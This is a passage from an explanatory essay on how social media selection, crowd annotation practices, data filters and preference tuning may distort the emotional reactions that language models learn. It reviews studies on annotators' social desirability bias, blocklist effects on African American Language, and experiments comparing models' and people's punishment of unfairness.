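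Most developers disclose less. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families whose parameters anyone can download. Only three met their standard for reporting which kinds of content the training data contained and in what proportions, and all three were among the 14 releases that also share substantial training data and code. Disclosure has sometimes become worse. Meta listed the sources and their proportions for its first Llama model, but the later Llama reports in the audit had no equivalent. The audit did not cover closed models such as GPT and Gemini, so it doesn't show how much social media their training data contains. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mainly describes technical and reference sites, which suggests that social media isn't the largest part of what its crawler collects, but the summary doesn't give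 a percentage.

Selection can be a serious problem even if furious text is a small share of the whole corpus. Suppose comments are 8.3% of a corpus, and 37.5% of them are furious, compared with 3% of the remaining text. Only about 6% of the corpus is then furious. But a language model predicts words from their context, so what it learns about reactions to an unfair dismissal depends mostly on text about unfair dismissals. Encyclopedias and software manuals rarely cover cases like Marek's. If 90% of the text on such cases came from comments, about 34% of it would be furious, even though only 3% of the people who heard about the dismissal were.

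## Do annotators report their real reactions?

Annotators may sometimes report a more acceptable reaction than the one they had, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. There is better evidence that labels depend on how a task is laid out and on annotators' attitudes. In many tasks, annotators also aren't asked how they reacted, so even an honest label may not record a reaction.

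### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose Ines's post includes the sentence "Our manager is a coward, and I hope he's next." Tom, a crowdworker who once lost a job because of a manager's mistake, could answer three questions about it:

| Question | Tom's answer |
|---|---|
| How do you feel about this text? | Pleased |
| How did its author feel? | Angry |
| Does it break a rule against insults? | Yes |

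All three answers are honest. But if a dataset records only that Tom marked the sentence as offensive, a researcher could wrongly conclude that it offended him.

Guidelines can confuse what annotators feel with what they think others would feel. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, defined offensive language for their annotators as language that is "highly offensive to certain individuals or groups" without being hate speech. Annotators who aren't offended then have to imagine whether someone else would be. One example in the instructions was a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting an American football team over its racist name. The instructions described the writer as making an anti-racist point but classified the tweet as offensive language. Annotators who followed the instructions had to label it offensive even if they agreed with it and felt no offence.

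Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked how offensive each post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone". The two ratings correlated at .86, so the researchers averaged them into one score. For posts chosen because they contained swearing, the correlation was only .70, so one rating accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Someone who doesn't mind swearing but knows that others do could answer 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. Averaging would give them the same score as someone who was mildly offended and answered 3 twice.

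The questions also differ in how much the answers reveal about the annotator. Tom reveals little about himself by saying that Ines is angry, but he may be embarrassed to admit that an insult pleased him. His judgement about a rule can be revealing too, for instance if he says a racist joke is harmless. Pressure to give acceptable answers should therefore most affect answers about the annotator's own feelings and least affect answers about the author's feelings.

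### Why people edit their answers

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labelling is much like answering a survey. Respondents understand the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into an answer and fit that answer to the options. At the last step, they may change their true answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. For example, Tom might tick "neutral" when his true answer is "pleased".

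Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer others would approve of instead of the accurate one. In a 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan found that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. People with something embarrassing to report edit their answers to avoid losing face in front of an interviewer or getting into trouble with someone else.

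Some of this editing is impression management, in which people try to influence what others think of them. Some is self-deception, in which they protect their self-image. If Tom knows he enjoyed the insult and hides it from the researchers, he is managing their impression of him. But if he thinks of himself as someone who never enjoys insults, he may not admit the pleasure even to himself, and would then give the same wrong answer in private.

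Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, propose that an answer is biased in this way only if four conditions hold:

1. The respondent has a person or organization in mind when answering, possibly themselves.
2. The respondent thinks this person or organization could learn the answer.
3. The respondent thinks it prefers a particular answer.
4. The respondent expects a different answer to have a cost, such as embarrassment or a fine.

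Annotation can meet all four conditions. The research team sees the labels, annotators can infer the answers it prefers from its instructions and examples, and it may refuse to pay for work it considers poor. Some teams also show annotators a suggested label and ask whether it is correct, which makes the preferred answer even clearer. But an annotator working through 50 tweets for a team they will never meet may not care what the team thinks of them.

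Nanes and Haim found in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics* that letting people enter their answers on a tablet, instead of telling an interviewer, can substantially increase their willingness to answer sensitive questions. Krumpal (2011) concluded in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* that the interviewer's characteristics, the survey's design and the situation all affect how much people misreport. Crowdworkers usually label alone at a screen, so they already avoid the pressure an interviewer creates.

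*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) cites a 1993 study by Fisher as evidence that neutral and third-person questions reduce socially desirable answers. Third-person questions are awkward for annotation, though, because "How would people feel about this text?" is a different question from "How do you feel about it?" Tom might report his own pleasure as what people would feel, but he might also take the question literally and describe everyone else.

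### How large is the bias in surveys?

Researchers can estimate the bias with a list experiment. One random group says how many of several ordinary statements apply to them, and another does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. Nobody has to say which statements apply. If the first group averages 1.7 statements and the second 1.9, the sensitive statement applies to about 20% of people. Researchers then compare this figure with the share who admit it when asked directly.

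Blair and colleagues describe a survey held after Kenya's 2007 election. Direct questions and a list experiment gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. People seem to have been more willing to admit taking the money than to admit that it influenced their vote.

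Across 30 years of list experiments, Blair and colleagues found that the bias was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. They also cite Tourangeau and Yan's finding that 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their drug use. The two results are compatible because the first is a share of everyone surveyed and the second is a share of drug users only. For something that people hide:

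reported share = true share × (1 − share of those people who hide it)

If 10% of a population uses drugs and half of the users deny it, a survey will underestimate drug use by only 5 percentage points. Similarly, if few annotators are amused by cruel jokes, they could all hide their amusement without changing a dataset's totals much, but the dataset would then contain no record of it.

Blair and colleagues found almost no evidence of bias in questions about prejudice. This result is the most relevant to hate speech labels, and it suggests that social desirability may distort them less than expected. But a list experiment hides answers only from other people, so it can't detect self-deception. The surveys also asked about general attitudes, and someone who openly admits a prejudice may still be embarrassed to say that a particular joke made them laugh.

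List experiments are also imprecise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Annotation studies often have only a few hundred annotators, so a single list experiment with that many people could easily miss a bias of several percentage points.

### What the layout of a task changes

A direct test of social desirability in annotation would change only how exposed annotators feel. For example, researchers could tell a random half of the annotators that someone will read their individual labels, then check whether the two halves label the same texts differently. Eckman and colleagues list several hypotheses about what affects label quality, including wording, order and suggested labels, but none concerns social desirability.

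The experiment by Kern and colleagues tested layout instead. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Every layout covered the same tweets:

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
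| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked the first label that seemed good enough and moved on, which survey researchers call satisficing. Seeing both options together may also have made them focus on the difference between the two. In the last two layouts, annotators applied each label less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired or bored. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

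The differences in the labels also appeared in the predictions of models trained on them. For offensive language, predictions from the model trained on single-screen labels had alphas of .68 to .75 with those from the other four models, which had alphas of .86 to .90 with each other.

Jacob Beck and colleagues found a larger effect of question order in an earlier experiment, which Kern and colleagues summarize. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In a later study, Beck and colleagues found that annotators became less likely to flag tweets as they worked through the task. If Tom saw Ines's post near the end of a session, he might not flag an insult that he would have flagged at the start.

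These results don't isolate the effect of social desirability. Annotators had the same privacy in every layout, so if they all overstated their disapproval by the same amount, the differences between layouts would stay the same. The results do show that labels can change even when the text and the kind of people reading it do not. The layout alone changed the share of text labeled as hate speech by up to 6.7 percentage points, which is within the range that Blair and colleagues found typical for sensitive survey questions. A test of social desirability would therefore have to keep the layout fixed.

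### What annotators' attitudes show

Sap and colleagues studied who finds a text offensive, and why. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. People who believed that hate speech is harmful rated the same posts as more racist (.53), and people with traditional values were more offended by swearing (.25). A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

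The most natural explanation is that people with different beliefs sincerely see different things in the same post. However, social desirability could produce a similar correlation. Two annotators might hold the same racist beliefs and react to the posts in the same way, but one wants to seem unprejudiced, so she plays down her beliefs in the questionnaire and rates the posts as very racist. The other doesn't care how he looks and reports both his beliefs and his reactions honestly. Their answers would show the same pattern that Sap and colleagues found.

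The study can't show how much of the correlation comes from sincere differences, because the same people self-reported both their beliefs and their ratings. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) found that crowdworkers' politics, personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes affected how accurately they labelled misogynistic tweets, but it didn't test whether they were reporting their real reactions.

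The two explanations call for different remedies. More privacy might reveal reactions that annotators hide, but it won't help if they sincerely disagree. In that case, averaging their ratings may produce a score that describes nobody's reaction. For example, if five people find a post harmless and five find it appalling, their average rating could be "mildly offended".

### Language models as annotators

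Researchers increasingly use language models to label text. A model has no reputation or income to protect, so Blair and colleagues' conditions don't obviously apply to it. When researchers say a model has social desirability bias, they mean its answers lean towards what people approve of.

Chapala and colleagues found this pattern when they asked three models to answer survey questions as simulated Americans. They suspect it comes largely from developers training models not to express harmful stereotypes. Rewording the questions, partly by putting them in the third person, brought two of the three models closer to real respondents. But most of the average improvements were not reliable once the researchers allowed for the small number of questions.

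Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for a similar bias in annotation. He gave three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) six tasks: detecting hate speech, offensive language, irony, emotion, sentiment and views on abortion in tweets. Each model did each task with four different prompts. Kotte then compared the models' labels with the dataset's reference labels, using two error rates:

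false benign rate = harmful texts labelled benign / all harmful texts

false alarm rate = benign texts labelled harmful / all benign texts

With a neutral prompt, the models made very different errors:

| Task and model | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language, Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language, Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
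| Hate speech, Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech, Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets. Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled more than half of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and estimated that 75.2% and 70.6% of all the tweets were hateful, when the correct figure was 43.0%.

Zephyr's estimate was exactly 43.0%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Of the 500 tweets, 215 were hateful and 285 were not. Zephyr missed about 68 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the others. The total was correct, but 136 labels were wrong, and a model trained on them would learn from every one of those mistakes. In general:

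estimated share = true share × (1 − false benign rate) + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Whether the errors cancel depends on how common hate speech is. If Zephyr had the same error rates on a collection in which only 10% of tweets were hateful, it would estimate that about 28% were (.10 × .684 + .90 × .239). A researcher who had checked only the total on the first collection would not expect this overestimate.

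All three models also understated opposition to abortion. In the reference labels, 67.5% of 280 tweets were against it. With the neutral prompt, the estimate was 27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9% for each of the other two models. With the other prompts, every estimate was 14 to 43 points too low. The models tended to choose "none", the label for tweets that take no position.

Kotte interprets these errors as forms of social desirability bias, attributing them to Zephyr's reluctance to apply a harsh label, Mistral's and Qwen2.5's avoidance of seeming permissive, and a tendency in all three to soften strong opinions. This explanation is hard to test from the errors alone because it covers errors in both directions. The models also performed poorly on some less sensitive tasks. Zephyr's average F1 was lower for sentiment (.60) than for hate speech (.72), and Mistral's was about .62 for both irony and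 hate speech.

Two of Kotte's prompts come closer to testing whether models adjust their answers to an audience, as people do. In one, Kotte told the model that it was being evaluated for alignment with human values, and in the other, Kotte described it as a "deterministic text-classification function". If the models were adjusting to an audience, these prompts should have pushed their answers in opposite directions, but both lowered all three models' estimates of hate speech. On abortion, both lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition and raised Qwen2.5's. Some of these changes were only a few points and may partly reflect chance, but the results give little support to the idea that the models were adjusting to an audience.

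Kotte doesn't claim to have found the cause, since the three models differ in their original training, data and later tuning. Each has about seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and larger models may make different errors. The reference labels came from human annotators, who may not have reported their real judgements either. If they were reluctant to call some tweets hateful, some of the model outputs counted as false alarms may have been correct.

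## What do crowdwork and data filtering leave out?

Crowdwork tends to leave out strong reactions that only some people have, so a dataset can record "neutral" for a text that deeply hurt some of its labellers. Filters tend to leave out coarse, informal or dialect writing. Both can happen even if everyone is sincere.

### How a hurtful joke becomes "neutral"

Suppose researchers ask crowdworkers how they feel about a joke in which a man loses his job and starts drinking. Seven people open the task. The joke would deeply hurt four of them and wouldn't affect the other three. After seeing a content warning, two of those four quit. The two who stay answer "hurt" and the other three answer "neutral". The researchers store the majority answer, "neutral", although the joke would have hurt most of the people who opened the task.

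There are good reasons for content warnings, but the people whom a text would hurt most have the most reason to leave when they see one, and it is unclear how many do. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) put a warning at the very start of the task and told workers where to find help with emotional distress. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators could skip a news article and its comments for personal reasons, but none did.

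Guidelines and training then make annotators more alike. In that study, annotators first labelled a shared set of articles and received feedback so they could adjust their criteria. This helps when they are judging whether a comment meets a definition of hate speech, but when they are asked how they feel, similar feedback could teach Tom to report other people's reactions instead of his own.

Many tasks also include test questions with fixed answers to catch people who click at random. An instruction to tick a particular box catches them without penalizing anyone for what they feel. But if the researchers use the joke as a test question with "neutral" as the fixed answer, Tom fails because the joke hurt him.

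Researchers can reject work they consider poor, and rejections can keep a worker from getting future jobs. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recruited only people whose past clients had approved over 98% of their work. If a worker had an unusual reaction in one task out of ten and clients rejected the work each time, the worker's approval rate would fall to 90%, too low for a study like this.

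Rejections seem to be rare, at least on the research platform Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined 712,930 submissions there. Of the submissions that researchers had either approved or rejected, more than 99% were approved. Fear of rejection may therefore change more labels than rejection does.

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per task, which also discourages them from thinking about a text for long. At a hypothetical rate of 5 cents per label, a worker who takes 14 seconds per text earns about $12.90 an hour, and one who takes 40 seconds earns $4.50. The German development agency GIZ (2026) describes systems that monitor data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time, which adds to their stress. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on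 data workers in the United States, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems.

The final step is the majority vote, which researchers use because it corrects random mistakes. If a question has one right answer and each annotator independently finds it 70% of the time, the majority of five annotators is right 84% of the time. But the right answer to "How do you feel?" depends on the person. If the joke would hurt 40% of all readers, a random group of five would produce a majority for "hurt" 32% of the time, and a group of 25 only 15% of the time. Hiring more annotators therefore makes the minority's reaction more likely to disappear.

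There is evidence that disagreement between annotators isn't just random error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment with 165 crowdworkers in the United States. Two randomly drawn labels for the same text were 10 percentage points more likely to differ when other human annotators had disagreed about the text than when they had agreed. Random clicking would have produced about the same disagreement on both kinds of text. The crowdworkers may have reacted differently to the divisive texts or found them harder to understand, but a majority vote removes the disagreement in either case.

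### Following the rules to get paid

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* shows how workers deal with these pressures. In the first part of the study, 109 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a large crowdwork platform, labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not. They then labelled 15 others with six options: five kinds of hate speech, most of them specific to women, and "not hate speech". The researchers compared the workers' labels with their own, which an expert in discrimination and media law had finalized.

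The table, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of workers' labels that were any kind of hate speech:

| Options | Tweets the researchers called hateful | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 28% |
| Six | 75% | 50% |

With six options instead of two, workers flagged far more tweets but were hardly better at telling the two groups apart. They may have assumed that most tweets should get one of the five hate speech labels. With two options, they chose "not hate speech" in 25 of 47 labels for tweets that the researchers had classified as threats or violent abuse. A majority vote could easily have recorded some of these tweets as harmless.

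Workers who said they cared more about acting on their moral principles agreed less with the researchers' labels (a correlation of −.61). The researchers suggest that accurate labelling requires workers to suppress their own values. A simpler explanation is that these workers also flagged more tweets as hateful (.57). The researchers had labelled 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful, so flagging more would tend to lower a worker's agreement with them, whatever the reason.

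The second part of the study supports the researchers' explanation better. They interviewed nine other MTurk workers, who shared their screens and talked through their decisions. All nine used the platform mainly for the money, and most put the instructions before their own views because they feared losing pay. One avoided subjective answers because many clients refuse to pay for them. Another followed clients' definitions of hate speech without always agreeing with them, although she said she sometimes got into trouble for standing by her values. A third felt free to take his own view because he had built enough status on the platform.

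The interviews also suggest that a label can depend on the worker's mood that day. One man said that on days when he was tired of how sensitive everyone is, he might choose "not hate speech". He also described a tweet that didn't irritate him but seemed aggressive. He wanted a middle option, but there wasn't one, and he chose "hate speech".

Nine people are too few to show how common these habits are, and they were talking to researchers who were paying them. But people in that position have more reason to exaggerate how carefully they follow instructions than to admit that their mood affects their work.

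### When workers stop reacting

Workers can also stop feeling a reaction. Participants in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* felt distressed when they first viewed such material but reacted less as they saw more of it. One investigator felt physically sick at first but almost nothing after a few weeks. New kinds of material still provoked a strong response.

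*When Testing AI Tests Us*, a review about people who test AI systems for harmful behaviour, describes the same desensitization among content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. It treats this as a natural way of adapting to the work. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* quotes a worker named Murmu as saying that in the end "you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank", though she still had nightmares about the images.

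Murmu's case shows that work can harm people who feel little while doing it. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The moderators were surveyed only once, so the results can't prove that exposure caused the distress. The survey also missed moderators who had already quit, some perhaps because they found the content unbearable.

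A label records only the reaction at the moment of labelling. If Tom labels hateful posts for two months, he might honestly call a post upsetting in the first week and a similar one neutral in the eighth. Neither label would record a nightmare he had later. The effect is probably weaker for tweets than for the images investigators and moderators see, but one of the MTurk workers said hate speech tasks were so exhausting that she left her computer about every half hour.

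Habituation matters for the argument about value because it could affect what people perceive as wrong, as well as how upset they feel. Two of the law enforcement participants were uneasy about their weaker reactions, and the researchers link this unease to possible changes in the participants' core principles of right and wrong. But a calmer annotator may notice details that a shocked one misses, so the first reaction isn't always more accurate.

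### When a language model does the task

Some crowdworkers have a language model do their work, so their answers may not record any person's reaction. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), MTurk workers summarized medical abstracts for $1 each. A classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries flagged 15 of 46 summaries (33%) on a strict setting and 21 (46%) on a looser one. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated model use at about 30%. Use fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use models or made it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste. Summarizing is slow for people and easy for a model, so these figures are a poor guide to how often workers use models for quick emotion labels.

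Later estimates depend heavily on the platform. In a 2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin suspected language model use in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, but they could not confirm it. Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence because 408 Prolific workers shared their ChatGPT histories and submission records. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. The true share could be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower because the study covered only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

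When workers did use ChatGPT, it supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference, in 55% of the assisted submissions. Just 5% of workers were responsible for 64% of assisted submissions, so a dataset with few annotators could have no ChatGPT-assisted answers or many, depending on whether it includes one of these workers.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 11% said yes when asked directly, and a list experiment, which hides individual answers, gave 14%. Yet 68% of the 408 workers who shared their histories had used AI for a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used it for a study (.63 × .68). Even the list experiment seems to have missed most of them. Some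 people may have forgotten, or may not have counted one quick question as help.

Model-written answers tend to lack the strong reactions that people express. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a comparison of language models' answers with answers people gave before ChatGPT's release. The human answers were more concrete and emotionally charged, and contained more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A worker who uses a model to polish an angry answer may therefore hide both the anger and the prejudice behind it.

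Trying to remove model-written answers can introduce another bias. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers about crowdsourced writing. Of the 44 who had noticed model-written answers, 43% had relied on signs such as overly fluent or generic text, and 57% had excluded suspected answers. Filtering on such signs could exclude people who naturally write calm, tidy sentences.

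### What filters remove from pretraining text

Filters affect far more text than annotators do. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any page that contains a listed word, so one comment can cause a long discussion to be removed. If each of 100 comments on a page independently has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, the page has a 63% chance of being removed (1 − .99¹⁰⁰).

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied how filtering affects African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. They compared C4, a widely used collection of web text, with a version made without its blocklist. Their figures imply that the blocklist removed about 8% of all pages, but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language. But the classifier made many mistakes. Three native speakers checked samples of the pages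 it chose and found features of the language in fewer than half. Some of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

Developers also use classifiers to remove toxic or low-quality text. Toxicity classifiers usually train on annotators' labels, so the problems with those labels can affect billions of pages that no annotator ever reads. A quality classifier typically compares a page with a reference collection, such as Wikipedia. A simple version adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

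score = 1 / (1 + e^−total)

Words that are more common in the reference collection than on ordinary web pages get positive weights, and the others get negative ones. In an invented example, "committee" and "published" each have a weight of +1, and "mama" and "crying" each have a weight of −1. A page with the first pair scores .88, and a page with the second pair scores .12. The classifier measures how much each page resembles the reference collection, not whether its author was honest or perceptive.

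Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. But most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations in African American Language than tweets and hip hop lyrics, which people may write partly as a performance. This could bring the remaining text closer to everyday speech if such transcripts weren't rare online.

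The evidence on personal writing is mixed. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to see whose pages ten filters would remove. When they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, three quality classifiers removed 16–21% of those from a group of sites typified by the words "blog" and "like". A classifier trained on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma".

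However, nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations'. A set of rules about features such as length and repetition removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations', and it removed an especially small share of the blogs. Companies' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, which filters penalize. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors.

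Filtering therefore removes only some personal writing, and probably removes more of it when the author swears, writes in a dialect or covers subjects that the reference collection lacks. Neither study measured emotion, so it's unclear how much more often filters remove an angry or grieving post than a calm one by the same person. Blocklists and toxicity classifiers give the strongest reason to expect a difference, since people often swear or insult others when they are angry.

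### Why raters prefer calm answers

Preference tuning also favours calm, for a different reason. Developers usually ask raters to judge whether an answer is helpful, accurate and harmless, not whether it expresses the raters' own feelings. An indignant reply to Ines's question about Marek could lose points for calling the manager a coward and for assuming without proof that he acted on purpose, while a calm reply would avoid both penalties.

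Training can turn a moderate preference into an almost universal one. In a standard method, a second model learns a score for each reply from the raters' choices:

chance that raters prefer calm = 1 / (1 + e^−(calm score − indignant score))

If raters choose the calm reply 70% of the time, the difference between the scores is about .85. The chatbot then trains to produce higher-scoring replies. In theory, this changes how often it gives each reply as follows:

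new odds of calm = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If β = .2 and the chatbot used to give both replies equally often, the new odds are about 69 to 1 in favour of the calm reply. The chatbot then gives the indignant reply only about 1% of the time, although 30% of the raters' choices favoured it.

This calculation shows how preference tuning could remove indignation, but it doesn't measure how much any company's guidelines do so. Real chatbots produce many different replies, and some guidelines may reward warmth or sympathy. Users also often need a calm reply. Ines may get better advice from one even if anger is the right response to what happened.

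### Why opposite distortions need not cancel out

Platforms tend to amplify strong reactions, while the practices described here tend to remove them. The two could partly offset each other, but only if they affected the same reactions to the same degree. Suppose 100 people react to Marek's dismissal. Platforms triple the amount of text from outraged people, and filters then keep 60% of outraged text, 20% of text from people who are hurt or frightened, and all the text from people who are mildly annoyed. The hurt and frightened lose the most because, in this example, they write more personally and swear more:

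| Reaction | People | Texts after amplification | Texts after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outraged | 20 | 60 | 36 |
| Hurt or frightened | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Mildly annoyed | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the final text, outraged texts outnumber hurt or frightened ones nine to one, though the two groups of people were equally large. Strong reactions still make up 40% of the text, the same share as among the people, so a developer who checked only that figure would wrongly think the two distortions had cancelled out.

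The distortions can also affect different stages of training. Platforms influence which posts are used in pretraining, majority votes change the labels, and raters' choices change how a chatbot answers. A model could train on too many outraged posts about dismissals, then on labels that call a cruel joke about unemployment neutral, and then on ratings that favor discussing both calmly. These distortions wouldn't cancel out, because the neutral labels and calm replies don't show how many people were outraged, and the outraged posts don't restore Tom's answer about the joke.

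## Do trained models reproduce what people feel or what people display?

In experiments, models' reactions to unfairness look more like what people show in public than what they report in private. The models' reported emotions are stronger, their responses are more uniform, and personal cost restrains them less. However, a model that had only learned the rule "punish unfairness" would behave similarly, and researchers can't tell from the existing experiments which explanation is correct.

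### What each hypothesis predicts

A model trained on human text and labels might reproduce the reactions people would report in private (the feeling hypothesis) or the reactions they show to others (the display hypothesis). Neither hypothesis requires the model to feel anything.

The predictions differ only where people's private and public reactions differ. Suppose 50 people who know Marek write online that his dismissal is a disgrace. In private, a few are furious, most are mildly annoyed, and only three would give up a day's pay to help him. A model trained on the posts would learn from 50 similar condemnations and no examples of someone deciding that helping him would cost too much.

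| | Feeling hypothesis | Display hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of reported outrage | Close to private reports | Stronger than private reports |
| Variation in reactions | About as much as in private | Less than in private |
| Effect of personal cost | People's reluctance to pay carries over | Cost makes little difference |

The first row applies to outrage, which people sometimes exaggerate. People tend to leave fear and other unpleasant feelings out of their posts, as Ines did, so the display hypothesis predicts that a model will report too little of those feelings.

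### An anonymous game about unfair splits

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in a game in which an observer can pay to punish unfairness. In the first study, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played, along with 4,068 model agents, 1,017 each from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's prompt included the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

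In each round, two simulated players have earned 30 points together. The first proposes a split, from 15:15 to 20:10 in the proposer's favour, and the second has to accept it. The observer reports an emotion, receives 10 points, and then chooses whether to punish the proposer. Punishing costs the observer 0 to 9 points and reduces the proposer's earnings to zero, but the second player gains nothing. The observer then reports an emotion again. Each observer played 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten costs.

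People reported valence and arousal by clicking on a grid, and models wrote two numbers, each from −100 to 100. After unfair splits, all four models reported more negative valence than people did. The table gives the size of that difference and the cost-adjusted correlation between valence and punishment after unfair splits. A negative correlation means worse feelings went with more punishment.

| | Valence after unfair splits, relative to people | Correlation of valence with punishment |
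|---|---|---|
| People | – | −.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | −40 | −.10 |
| o3-mini | −26 | −.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −19 | −.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −48 | −.62 |

GPT-3.5's ratings were 40 points below people's after unfair splits, but they were also 46 points below after fair ones, so the 40-point gap doesn't show a stronger reaction to unfairness. By contrast, o3-mini's ratings were 21 points above people's after fair splits and 26 points below them after unfair ones, so they fell about 47 points further than people's when a split was unfair.

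The models also punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in 30% of rounds, for example, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing in about 84%.

People punished more as the split became more unfair. The models' rate of punishment instead jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high up to 20:10. A program given the split, the cost and the reported emotion predicted the models' choices more accurately (88–99%) than people's (77%).

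The cost of punishing clearly affected people's decisions, although the highest price was only 0.09 yuan (about one US cent). It generally affected the models less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as the price rose. Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of unfairness's effect on punishment came through emotion. From low to high cost, this part shrank by almost half in people but tripled in o3-mini.

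### Why anonymity matters

The game was anonymous and each round involved new players, so punishing couldn't earn anyone a reputation. The human ratings are therefore probably closer to felt emotion than a social media post would be. If people had played in front of friends, their answers would have been another public display, and we would have learned little about private feelings by comparing them with the models.

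People's ratings aren't a perfect measure of what they feel. Jordan and Rand's experiments suggest that concern for reputation can increase outrage even when nobody is watching. If that happened here, people's ratings were higher than the unfairness alone would have produced, and the models' ratings were higher still.

Asking about emotion also changes the results. In a second study, Liu and colleagues had the model agents play with and without emotion questions, and the agents punished more with them. So did 76 people who played some rounds with the questions and some without. A separate group of 66 people solved arithmetic problems on the same grid instead, and this didn't change how often they punished. The emotion questions increased punishment more in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. The questions therefore account for some of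 the difference in punishment between people and the first three models.

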